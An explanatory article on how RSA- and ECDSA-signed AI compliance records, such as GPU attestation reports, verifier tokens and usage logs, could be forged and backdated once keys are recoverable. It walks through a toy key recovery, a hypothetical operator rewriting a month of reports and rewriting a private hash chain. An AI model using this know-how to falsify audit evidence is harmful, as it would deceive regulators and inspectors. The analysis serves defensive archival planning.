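# Retroactive forgery of AI compliance records signed with ECDSA or RSA

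## What is a signed AI compliance record, and what does its signature prove?

An AI compliance record is a stored statement about AI hardware or its use, kept so that a regulator, auditor or customer can later check whether the operator followed a rule. A hospital may have to show which version of a diagnostic model produced a result, and a data centre may have to show which firmware its chips ran in a given month. The party under inspection usually stores the records itself, so an unsigned file would be weak evidence. A digital signature lets outsiders check that a record came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since.

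Most signatures on these records use RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme such as ECDSA (Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm). A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both. Anyone who then computes a signing key from public data can commit retroactive forgery by creating new records with old dates and signing them. These records will pass every check that a genuine record passes. How much this damages an archive depends first on what the signature on an old record proved to begin with.

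### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and the related SHA-384 produces 384. The same file always yields the same hash, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. A record can therefore contain the hash of a very large model instead of the model itself. An inspector who later obtains the model file can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record.

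A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Computing the public key from the private key is quick, but RSA and ECDSA are secure only if the reverse computation is impractically slow.

To sign a message, the owner of a private key hashes the message and combines the hash with the key to produce a number, the signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed.

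A public key on its own does not identify its owner. A certificate authority identifies the owner by signing a certificate, which states that the key belongs to a particular chip, company or person. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that the inspector has decided in advance to trust. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a typical chain for the company's server processors. A 4,096-bit RSA root key certifies an intermediate RSA key of the same length, which certifies an ECDSA key unique to the chip. The two RSA certificates are valid for 25 years and the chip's certificate for seven.

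Authorities sometimes revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance because a key has leaked. They publish a signed list of revoked certificates or answer queries online, and an inspector who doesn't check for revocation may accept a signature made with a leaked key. Certificates and revocation data together make up the validation material, and there can be a lot of it. To check one signed statement from an Intel processor, Intel (2023) requires two revocation lists, a signed description of the current patch levels and a signed description of the Intel program that produced the statement. If an operator archives the records without this material, it may be impossible to check them properly ten years later.

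### The main kinds of record

An attestation report is a statement about a chip's identity, firmware and configuration, signed by the chip itself. Every H100, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, has its own elliptic-curve key pair for signing these reports. The party requesting a report sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number. The GPU collects its measurements (hashes of firmware and of selected hardware settings), adds the nonce and signs them together. The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The report describes only part of the chip's state, because measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical and NVIDIA's engineers had to choose which settings to include.

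A list of hashes means little until a verifier compares it with the values the manufacturer expects. The verifier then issues a signed result, which for many archives is more useful to keep than the list. NVIDIA runs such a verifier in the cloud and describes its output as a bundle of signed attestation tokens, one for the overall result and one for each device. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a GPU's token contains: whether the report's signature was valid, whether the nonce matched, whether the certificate was valid, expired or revoked, which driver and firmware versions were running, and whether the measurements matched the reference values.

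The server's main processor can also produce signed statements. In confidential computing, the processor isolates a virtual machine even from the server's owner, and the customer needs proof that the isolation is on. Intel calls this proof a quote. Its TDX technology produces quotes for whole virtual machines, and its older SGX technology produces them for smaller protected programs called enclaves. An Intel enclave on the machine generates an attestation key, and another enclave certifies it with a second key, unique to the processor, for which Intel has issued a certificate. The attestation key then signs the quotes. AMD's counterpart is SEV-SNP, and the *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (AMD, 2025) defines the format of its reports.

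One archived file can combine several of these. In Intel's "composite attestation," Intel's verifier checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verifier, and embeds the token NVIDIA returns in its own signed token.

Software under the operator's control writes usage and training logs, which record which job ran, on what data and with which model. The operator chooses the log format and the signing key.

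### Which algorithm signs which record

P-256 and P-384 are standard elliptic curves for ECDSA, with 256-bit and 384-bit keys. RSA uses different mathematics and much longer keys. The vendors' documents show that all three are in use.

NVIDIA's tables list P-384 for nearly every item. NVIDIA specifies it for the firmware of the management controller, the main processor and a reprogrammable chip in its servers, and NVIDIA (2025) specifies it for network devices. The GPU very probably uses the same curve. NVIDIA also documents a function in its attestation software kit for verifier tokens in the ES384 format, which is ECDSA on P-384. Intel's quotes use P-256. The quote format reserves a code for P-384, but the 2023 manual marks it as "currently not supported", and enclaive, a confidential-computing vendor, says the processor's certifying key also uses P-256.

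RSA appears mostly in the verifiers' results. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, signs its tokens with an RSA variant called PS384, but customers can request another variant, RS256, for compatibility with other systems. The token service described in Alibaba Cloud's *How remote attestation works* also uses RS256.

| Record | Whose key signs it | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU attestation report | The GPU | Elliptic curve, very probably P-384 |
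| Firmware measurements of other server parts (NVIDIA) | The part itself | ECDSA P-384 |
| GPU verifier token (NVIDIA) | The verifier | ECDSA P-384 |
| TDX or SGX quote (Intel) | An enclave on the processor | ECDSA P-256 |
| SEV-SNP attestation report (AMD) | The processor | ECDSA P-384, under RSA-4096 certificates |
| Trust Authority token (Intel) | The verifier | RSA |
| Cloud attestation token (Alibaba Cloud) | The verifier | RSA |
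| Usage or training log | The operator | The operator's choice, often Ed25519 or ECDSA |

Ed25519, in the last row, is a close relative of ECDSA that uses another 256-bit curve. Hardware can limit which of these algorithms an operator can use. Many operators keep signing keys in a TPM, a security chip on the server's main board. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, according to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026).

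The difference between the curves became urgent in early December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. The NSA also asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and accepted P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that an attack needing no quantum computer has probably broken or badly weakened the 256-bit curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the NSA could have issued the same list without a new attack.

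According to Garrett, the advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems, although cryptographers had rated P-256 as stronger, and Google's Chrome browser is withdrawing its trust from intermediate certificates on P-256 while still accepting those on 2,048-bit RSA. This is hard to reconcile with Hurst's reading. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat. On balance the evidence favours Valsorda's view, though nobody has published an attack or its cost. Archived Intel quotes and Ed25519 logs may therefore become forgeable well before AMD reports do, even when they all come from the same server on the same day.

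### One record in detail

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) describes the layout of a usage record from a commercial platform for AI in medicine, pharmaceuticals and finance. Each AI job produces one record, which contains eight 256-bit hashes and a signature over them.

| Field | What the hash covers |
|---|---|
| Context | The identifier of the job or workflow |
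| Model | The model file or its parameters |
| Code | The software image that ran |
| Input | The input data or configuration |
| Output | The results |
| Policy | The rules in force, or the identifier of an ethics approval |
| Environment | The hardware's own attestation |
| Link | The previous record, or the chain of records so far |

The hashes take up 256 bytes. Kao allows 64 to 256 bytes for the signature, so a record takes 320 to 512 bytes however large the job was. The platform signs with Ed25519, and Kao designed the signature field so that a post-quantum signature can replace the Ed25519 one later. However, 256 bytes is too small for ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, whose smallest signature takes 2,420 bytes.

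Someone who has only the record learns almost nothing from it, since a hash does not reveal the data behind it. An inspector has to obtain the model, the code and the data separately, hash them and compare the results with the record. The link field ties each record to the one before, so removing or reordering records in the middle of the log breaks the chain. This establishes the order of the records but not when they were made, and none of the eight fields is a date. Kao mentions timestamps among the things such records generally contain, but in this layout a time can be included only in the data behind one of the hashes.

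### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed the record's exact bytes. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* (Maniatis, Giuli and Baker, 2018) explains that the public key lets anyone verify that the signer knew the private key, but the signer need not be the key's owner. Keys do leak, and Garrett estimates that extracting one from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars.

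The signature does not show when it was made. AMD's attestation report is 1,184 bytes long, and the processor signs the first 672. Those bytes hold the virtual machine's measurement, firmware version numbers, policy settings and normally a chip identifier, but no date field. The virtual machine may supply 64 bytes of its own, which could include a time, but AMD notes that the firmware "does not interpret this data". Intel's quote also has 64 bytes for this purpose and no date field. If an archived report has a date, other software wrote it, usually the operator's.

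Verifier tokens carry a date. For example, Alibaba Cloud's *EAT profile of the remote attestation service* (2025) defines a field called "iat" for the time of issue. The verifier copies this time from its clock. Checking the signature confirms that the time has not changed since signing, but whoever holds the verifier's key can sign a token with any time in that field.

The nonce, firmware version and certificates in a record do not fix its date. A nonce shows the person who just chose it that the report is fresh, but to an inspector ten years later it is only a random number unless someone independent recorded when it was sent. A firmware version suggests an earliest date, because the chip could hardly have run the firmware before AMD wrote it. It sets no latest date, though, and a forger can pick the version that was current on the claimed date. AMD creates a chip's certificate whenever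 someone requests it and sets its validity to start one day before the request. An operator who saved the reports from 2027 but fetched the certificates in 2032 would therefore hold certificates that start in 2032.

A signature also does not show that the content is true. The measurement in an AMD report is taken when the virtual machine launches, so it identifies the software that the machine started with but not what the operator then did with it. With logs, a dishonest operator could have the system sign records of events that never happened. Kao's definition of security for usage records does not count this as a break. It describes a game in which an attacker may ask the system to sign a record of any event, and wins only by producing a valid record that the system did not generate. Chip reports are better evidence in this respect, because the operator does not normally hold the chip's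 key.

Doubt about who signed, and when, can help dishonest signers and harm honest ones. Maniatis and colleagues take the case of someone who has signed a burdensome contract. The signer can try to escape a genuine obligation by claiming that the key leaked, which is called repudiation. But someone whose key really was stolen cannot disown a statement that the thief signed if nobody can tell whether it was signed before or after the theft.

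### Three dates and a fictional operator

Suppose an operator has 10,000 AI chips, each with its own key, and each chip produces one signed report an hour. That makes 240,000 reports a day and 87.6 million a year. If the reports are as long as AMD's, a year of them fills about 104 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Kao measured 250,000 signature verifications a second on a 16-core server, and at that rate checking a year's reports would take about six minutes. Kao's figure is for Ed25519 signatures, however, and P-384 signatures take longer to verify.

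One report in this archive has the date 14 March 2027 in its text. Its signing date is the day someone actually signed it, which may differ from the date in the text. Its preservation date is the day someone created independent evidence that the signed report existed, for example by lodging its hash with an outside party. The break date is the first day anyone can recover the signing key from public data. In the timeline below, the break date is 1 June 2034, chosen only for illustration.

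| Day | A genuine report | A forged report |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2027 | The chip signs: signing date | Nothing happens |
| 15 March 2027 | An outside party receives the hash: preservation date | Nothing happens |
| 1 June 2034 | Break date | Break date |
| 20 September 2035 | The report is in the archive | The forger writes "14 March 2027" and signs: signing date |
| 21 September 2035 | The report is in the archive | Earliest day on which the forger might lodge the hash |

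Both reports carry the same date and a valid signature, but the preservation date distinguishes them. Nobody can preserve evidence of a signed report before it exists, so the signing date *s* is no later than the preservation date *p*. If *p* falls before the break date *b*, then *s* does too, and nobody can have signed the report with a key recovered from public data. If *p* falls on or after *b*, or if nobody preserved any evidence, the signature fits either column of the table.

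This argument does not rely on the date in the report's text. Preserving the report on 15 March 2027 shows that it existed by that day. It does not show that the chip signed it on 14 March rather than in February, nor does it help if a thief had already physically extracted the key from the chip.

The operator's archive will also have more than one break date, because its GPU reports, host quotes and verifier tokens use different algorithms. A certificate chain can be trusted only until the earliest break date among its keys, because a forger who recovers an authority's key can certify a new chip key without the real one. In a composite token, NVIDIA signs the inner token, which contains the findings about the GPU, and Intel signs the outer token. An inspector who checks both signatures can therefore rely on the GPU findings until both keys have been recovered. Only Intel signs the findings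 about the TDX quote, so a forger who recovers Intel's key can combine a genuine NVIDIA token with false statements about the host.

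## How could a record be forged years after the date it carries?

In the fictional archive, someone dates a report 14 March 2027 but signs it on 20 September 2035. The signature is valid because an inspector checks it using the record's hash, the signature and the public key, not the day of signing. Anyone with the private key can therefore produce a valid signature for a backdated record on any day, without tampering with a clock.

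### The private key is the only secret

An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e, where n is the product of two large primes. The private key is a third number, d. The signer converts the record's hash into a number h smaller than n. Moriarty (2016), in *PKCS #1*, the published specification of RSA, gives one equation for signing and one for checking:

signature = hᵈ mod n

h = signatureᵉ mod n

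"Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The inspector evaluates the second equation, hashes the record and checks whether the two results match. Real systems also pad the hash to the length of n, but the padding rules are public. An outsider knows every number in both equations except d.

In ECDSA the public key Q is a point on an elliptic curve. It equals [d]G, which means a fixed public point G added to itself d times under the curve's own rule for addition. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* sets out the signing steps. The signer picks a new secret number k, computes the point [k]G and keeps its horizontal coordinate as r. The signature is the pair (r, s), where

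s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

Here n is a public number that belongs to the curve, and k⁻¹ is the inverse of k, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k mod n. The inspector computes the point

[h × s⁻¹]G + [r × s⁻¹]Q

and accepts the signature if this point's horizontal coordinate equals r. The check works because Q is [d]G. The sum is therefore G taken (h + r × d) ÷ s times, and by the signing equation that number is k. The inspector arrives back at the signer's point [k]G without learning d or k.

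This equation has two secrets, but a forger has to find only the private key, d. The signer chooses a new k for every signature, so the forger can choose one too. NIST also allows a deterministic version, for devices without a good source of random numbers, in which the signer derives k from the private key and the message. A forger who has d can then produce exactly the signature that the chip would have made on the same text in 2027, so examining the signature cannot reveal who made it. The same is true of RSA when the padding has no random part.

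### A back-dated signature in small numbers

Suppose the public key is n = 3233 and e = 17. The owner signed with d = 2753 and kept that number secret. Years later a forger has only 3233 and 17.

The forger divides 3233 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and finds at the sixteenth that 3233 = 53 × 61. The forger then subtracts one from each factor and multiplies the results to get 52 × 60 = 3120. The owner's private key is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120. Since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1, the key is 2753.

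Next, the forger writes "Chip 4471 ran approved firmware on 14 March 2027". If the hash of this sentence is 2790, the signature is 2790²⁷⁵³ mod 3233, which is 65. The inspector computes 65¹⁷ mod 3233, gets 2790, which matches the hash, and accepts the record. The table compares the forged record with a genuine one that the owner signed in 2027, whose hash is 1773.

| Record | Day of signing | Hash | Signature | Inspector's result |
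|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 14 March 2027 | 1773 | 100 | 100¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1773 |
| Forged | 20 September 2035 | 2790 | 65 | 65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790 |

With real keys, only the first step, factoring the modulus, is hard. The modulus of a 2,048-bit key has 617 digits, and dividing it by one prime after another would never finish in practice. Once the forger has the factors, the remaining steps take a fraction of a second. A large quantum computer could find the factors with Shor's algorithm, which can also compute an ECDSA private key from Q and G. Ordinary computers can already factor short RSA keys. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), factorizations in September 2026 put the cost of breaking a 1,024-bit key at about $30 million. AMD's certificate keys are 4,096 bits long.

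A forger can also produce signatures without learning d. The same evaluation describes how Shea, Haller, Suhl, Heninger and Thomé forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures in August 2026 after sending about four billion queries to a device that signed raw, unpadded numbers. The preparation took about 1,200 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), and each later forgery takes about another 180 core-years. This attack does not work against a chip that signs only its own formatted reports.

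### How the operator could rewrite March 2027

Suppose the fictional operator ran 2,000 of its 10,000 chips on forbidden firmware throughout March 2027. Each chip signed 744 reports that month, so the archive holds about 1.5 million incriminating reports. In 2035, after the break date, a regulator announces an inspection.

For each of the 2,000 chips, the operator takes the public key from the chip's certificate and computes the private key. It then copies the chip's 744 genuine reports, replaces the forbidden measurement with the approved one, signs the copies and deletes the originals. Because the forged reports are copied from genuine ones, they have the real chip identifier and certificate, the right format and the right hourly timing.

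An outsider could use the same method against an honest operator by forging reports that show forbidden firmware on chips that never ran it. Kao's threat model allows for both cases. The attacker can copy every record the system produces, and can insert, delete and reorder records in storage.

### What a forger gains from each key

The operator in this example had to recover 2,000 keys. Another key might have saved most of that work.

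| Key the forger has | What the forger can sign | Reach in the fictional archive |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | Reports from that chip, for any past hour | 8,760 reports a year |
| The manufacturer's certificate key | Certificates for new keys, and with those keys reports in any chip's name | All 87.6 million reports a year, and other customers' reports |
| The verifier's key | Verification results with any time of issue | Every result from that verifier, but no chip report |
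| The log keeper's key | Log entries, including the links between them | Every log entry, but no chip report |

A forger with the manufacturer's key can certify a new key pair as chip 4471's and sign reports with it, even if no such chip exists. Mclean makes a similar point about firmware in the mailing-list thread *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kobeissi, 2025), where he says that a single root key for approving firmware often covers millions of devices, so recovering it compromises them all. The drawback for forging old records is that the false certificate gives chip 4471 a different public key from the one in its real certificate, and anyone who kept the real certificate can see the conflict. Recovering the chip's own key avoids this conflict.

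The log keeper's key is much more useful to an outsider than to the operator, who usually keeps the log and could always have signed false entries. Doing so was risky because a false entry had to match the chip's own report, which the operator could not sign. From the break date on, the operator can forge both the entry and the report.

### Why a privately held hash chain does not help

Kao's hash chain, which links each usage record to the one before, starts from a string of zeros, L₀. For each new record, the system hashes the previous value together with the record:

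Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The last value, the tip, summarises the whole log, so it changes if someone alters, removes or reorders any record.

But the formula contains no secret, so anyone can recompute it. Suppose the log has 1,000 records and its keeper wants to change number 500. The keeper edits that record, recomputes the chain values from 500 to 1,000, updates the link field in each later record and signs all 501 records again. The new chain has no gap, and every signature is valid. This takes little time even for a large log. Kao's software produced about 35,000 signed records a second on a single processor thread, using Ed25519. At that rate, if a log had one entry for each of the operator's 87.6 million yearly reports, its keeper could replace a year of records in about 42 minutes.

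Rewriting the log changes its tip, but an inspector can notice this only by knowing the old tip. Kao assumes that auditors compare tips. If only the log keeper holds the chain, auditors have no old tip to compare with the new one, and the keeper can present the new tip as the original. If an outside party had kept the 32-byte old tip, the change to record 500 would be obvious.

### Which guarantees survive the break date

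Cryptographers define security through games between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system. Kao defines three such games for audit logs, and a broken signature algorithm matters in some but not all of them.

A game between a challenger and an attacker defines audit integrity. The challenger creates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker has a quantum computer and may use it to compute hashes. It may also request a genuine signed record of any event, as often as it likes, while the challenger keeps a list of each requested event and its record. The attacker then submits one event with one record, and wins if the record passes verification and the pair is not on the list. A log has audit integrity if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning.

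Kao proves that this chance is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The proof assumes a post-quantum signature. If the log uses RSA or ECDSA, an attacker with a large enough quantum computer computes the private key from the public key at the start and succeeds every time.

In the second game, which tests binding, the attacker must produce one record that is valid for two different events. In the third, which tests non-equivocation, the attacker must produce two different logs that have the same tip and contain only valid records. The limits Kao proves for these two games depend only on the hash function. Even a forger with every signing key cannot build a second log with the old tip, which is why a single outside copy of the tip is so useful.

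Kao's first game is stricter than an archive needs. Under ECDSA, anyone can replace the s value in a signature with n − s and get a second valid signature on the same content, without any key. The record with the new signature is not on the challenger's list, so the attacker wins even though the event happened. Kao's proof treats a second signature on an old message as a forgery, but the definition of forgery Kao adopts requires a new message, so the proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption about the signature scheme than Kao states. The second signature does little harm to an archive, because the content of the record stays the same.

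### What the forger still cannot do

A forger cannot change copies that other people hold. If the regulator received the genuine reports in 2027, the operator can rewrite only its own archive, which will then contradict the regulator's copies. Both sets of signatures will be valid, so the inspector has to ask which archive has the better-documented history.

A forger also cannot make a new report match a hash that someone has already published. The signing key doesn't help, because computing a hash involves no key, and *Post Quantum Migration of Tor* (2025) notes that quantum algorithms threaten hash functions less directly than public-key schemes. Finding a second input for a given SHA-256 hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on ordinary computers and about 2¹²⁸ steps with Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum search. Finding two inputs that share a hash is easier when the forger can choose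 both, taking about 2¹²⁸ attempts on ordinary computers or, in theory, about 2⁸⁵ steps on a quantum computer. In Kobeissi's thread, Gagliardoni concludes that SHA-384 is long enough to restore the original margin, but doubts that such quantum attacks would run well in parallel. The easier attack helps only an operator who prepares both versions before publishing the hash, so someone who decides in 2035 to replace a report from 2027 would have to find a second input for the published hash.

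Finally, the forger cannot add a chip to a list that others already hold. If a manufacturer gave regulators a list of every chip it had made, a forger with the certificate key could not invent chips. If the list also included each chip's public key, false certificates for real chips would fail too. The forger could then forge records only for chips whose own keys they had recovered. In the example above, they would have to recover 2,000 chip keys instead of one certificate key.

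### Two other attacks that use the same mathematics

Retroactive forgery differs from harvest-now, decrypt-later, which *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) defines as recording encrypted communications today and decrypting them once a quantum computer can break the key exchange. That attack requires capturing the traffic as it passes, whereas a forger of old records needs to capture nothing in advance, because the public key will still be in the certificate in 2035. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, already protects most of it with the post-quantum encryption scheme ML-KEM. This keeps the traffic secret but doesn't protect the RSA and ECDSA signatures on stored records from forgery.

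Forging a live attestation is a different attack. The attacker uses a recovered key to convince a customer or inspector that a machine is currently running approved software. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) explains that trusted hardware is exposed to this because it authenticates its code and data with signatures that quantum computers threaten. The attacker has to answer a fresh nonce, so they need the key at the time of the check. Verifiers can stop the attack by refusing classical signatures from the break date on. They cannot apply the same rule to an archive, because the genuine reports from 2027 also have only classical signatures.

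### Where the names come from

The problem predates its names and most of the worry about quantum computers. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009) warned against relying on a signing time written inside a signed message unless there is reason to trust that time. NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing that guidance because other standards bodies now cover timestamps more fully.

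Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum consultancy, says in *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?* that Ivezic introduced the idea of a quantum version in 2018 as "Sign Today, Forge Tomorrow". Mike Ounsworth of the security company Entrust proposed the now more common name, "Trust-Now-Forge-Later", in Kobeissi's thread on 15 July 2025. Ounsworth was thinking mainly of devices whose trusted keys the maker sets at manufacture and cannot update. Blumenthal objected that most readers would see no point in forging today's session ten years from now, and doubted that anyone in 2035 would install firmware with a 2025 signature. In reply, Ounsworth gave the examples of passports valid for ten years and satellites already in orbit. Two days later another participant, John Jiang, gave an example closer to the problem of archives, in which someone stores a signed bitcoin transaction and later rewrites it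 under a forged signature.

Ivezic had accepted the new name by September 2025 in a note added to *Sign Today, Forge Tomorrow (STFT) or Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL) Risk*. That article mentions rewriting historical records, but it and Ivezic's *Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)* are mostly about malicious updates and false commands to industrial machines.

"Harvest now, forge later" has two meanings. Kao used it in November 2025 for retroactive forgery, in which an attacker copies audit records today and forges or alters them once quantum computers arrive. PQShield's *The Hidden Threat* reports that Konstantinos Karagiannis of the consultancy Protiviti uses it for an attack in which someone recovers a software vendor's key and sends out malicious updates.

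The confusion can affect decisions. In April 2026, developers and users of GnuPG, a widely used encryption and signing program, discussed whether post-quantum signatures were urgent. One view was that they could wait because the threat people talked about was later decryption. In response, Bohm (2026), in *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, gave the example of a forged signature on a contract supposedly signed 25 years earlier. Hansen (2026), in the same discussion, did not consider this serious, since a lawyer would repudiate the signature and demand other evidence. But a dishonest signer could use the same defence against a genuine contract.

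## How long must these records last, and when could their keys be recovered?

Forging an old record does harm only while someone may still rely on it. The danger to an archive therefore depends on how long the operator must keep its records, which laws and contracts determine, and on when their signing keys become recoverable. Nobody knows that date, and it became much harder to estimate in December 2026.

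### Retention periods in law

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or rates borrowers, to keep certain records for ten years after putting a system on the market or into service. These records include the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 47 allows the provider to sign this declaration electronically, so at least one kind of signed record may have to last ten years. Article 18 does not mention attestation reports, but a provider whose technical documentation cites them, for example to show which hardware trained a model, will need them for as long as the documentation.

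Logs have a much shorter minimum of six months. Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least that long, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national laws can set a different period.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI inside products that already need outside safety checks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A later start would not change the ten-year and six-month retention periods.

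The ten-year period starts when the system reaches the market, which may be long after a chip signed its report. Suppose a chip signs a report during a training run in December 2026, and the provider puts the finished system on the market in December 2028. The provider has to keep the documentation until December 2038, so a report that supports the documentation has to remain good evidence for twelve years.

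Developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can sign a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market. This documentation includes the amount of computing used in training, and signed usage logs could serve as evidence for that figure.

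In the United States, 15 CFR Part 762 requires exporters, including those that export controlled AI chips, to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, among them the export itself and any re-export or diversion that the exporter knows of. If a chip leaves the country in December 2026 and the buyer re-exports it in December 2030 with the exporter's knowledge, the exporter must keep its records until December 2035. Even after the period ends, the exporter may not destroy a record that an agency has asked for unless the agency agrees in writing.

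| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period | Earliest end for an event in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years from market entry | December 2036 |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs | 6 months | June 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of general-purpose models | 10 years from market entry | December 2036 |
| 15 CFR Part 762 | Export records | 5 years from the latest event | December 2031 |

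### The lifetime inequality

Let R be the number of years for which someone must be able to rely on a record. Let M be the number of years before the operator stops making records with classical signatures, and B the number of years until the break date, both counted from today. An archive that relies on its signatures alone needs

R + M < B

The operator signs its last classical record M years from now, and someone may rely on that record for R years afterwards. If the signing keys can be recovered sooner than R + M years from now, someone can forge at least some records while people may still rely on them. The mathematician Michele Mosca made this inequality well known for encrypted data, where R is how long the data must stay secret.

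A record signed in December 2026 and kept for ten years has an M of zero when considered alone, so its signature is sufficient only if the break date falls after December 2036. But if the operator keeps signing and needs three years to change algorithms, its last classical signature will date from December 2029. R + M is then 13 years, so the break must not happen before December 2039.

The fictional operator fails this test. It keeps the report of 14 March 2027 until March 2037, but the illustrative break date is 1 June 2034. For the last two years and nine months, a forger can imitate a report that the law still requires. The forger of September 2035 worked within this period. If the operator kept using classical signatures from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, it would hold about 263 million such reports on the break date, all still within their ten-year retention period.

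If an independent party preserved a report's hash before the break date, R no longer matters for that report, provided that this outside evidence survives. The result then depends on whether the operator can preserve each record before the break.

Published migration targets give a rough estimate of M. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI moved the target for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029.

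An executive order of 22 June 2026 set the US government's timetable. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) lists the order's main parts, including a pilot migration that the Department of Commerce must complete by the end of 2027. Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gave agencies their instructions two days after the order. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that high-value and high-impact systems must use post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and that agencies have until 2035 to finish the migration.

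| Whose target | Migration complete | Ten-year retention of the last classical record ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | First half of 2027 | First half of 2037 |
| Google's recommendation | 2029 | 2039 |
| US agencies, signatures on high-value systems | 2031 | 2041 |
| US agencies, all systems | 2035 | 2045 |

The order gives signatures a year longer than key exchange. That makes sense for live connections, where an impostor needs the key during the connection. For an archive, it adds another year of records that someone may later be able to forge.

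NIST's timetable is similar. The November 2024 draft of its transition plan, IR 8547, proposed discouraging 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and ending the approval of all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. According to Hurst, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants operators of critical systems to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031. These dates are administrative targets for replacing algorithms, not predictions of when anyone will break them.

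For attestation reports, M may depend on the hardware. An operator can use a software update to change the algorithm that signs its own logs, but a chip's signing key and the circuits or firmware that use it may be fixed for the life of the chip. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that buyers who neglect quantum resistance now could face "costly hardware replacement". Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors, before signing a contract, how they would change the algorithm a device uses to verify its firmware and whether that would require a new board. If the fictional operator bought its 10,000 chips in early 2027 and runs them for six years, it will keep producing reports with classical signatures until 2033 unless the manufacturer can change the signature algorithm with an update.

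### What a quantum computer would need

Until late 2026, most estimates of B were about quantum computers. Qubits, their basic units, are error-prone, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. An estimate for Shor's algorithm usually gives the number of physical qubits and the time needed to recover one key.

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group estimated that recovering a private key on the 256-bit curve Bitcoin uses, which has the same key length as P-256, would take no more than about 1,450 logical qubits. A superconducting machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and would finish in minutes. Craig Gidney, also at Google, estimated in May 2025 that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA modulus would take just under a million such qubits and just under a week.

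In the same month as Google's estimate, researchers at the start-up Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology published an estimate for machines that use single atoms as qubits. These machines are slower, but they can bring distant qubits together, so error correction needs fewer qubits. The researchers calculated that 10,000 atoms might be enough to run Shor's algorithm on keys of practical size. With 26,000 atoms, a P-256 key would take a few days, and a 2,048-bit RSA key would take ten to a hundred times longer.

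In both comparisons, a quantum computer would break P-256 before RSA, although P-256 is harder to break with the best published attacks on ordinary computers. Shor's algorithm solves both problems efficiently, so the resources it needs depend mainly on key length, and a 256-bit key is much shorter than an RSA key. An archive's Intel quotes would therefore probably become forgeable before its RSA-signed verifier tokens.

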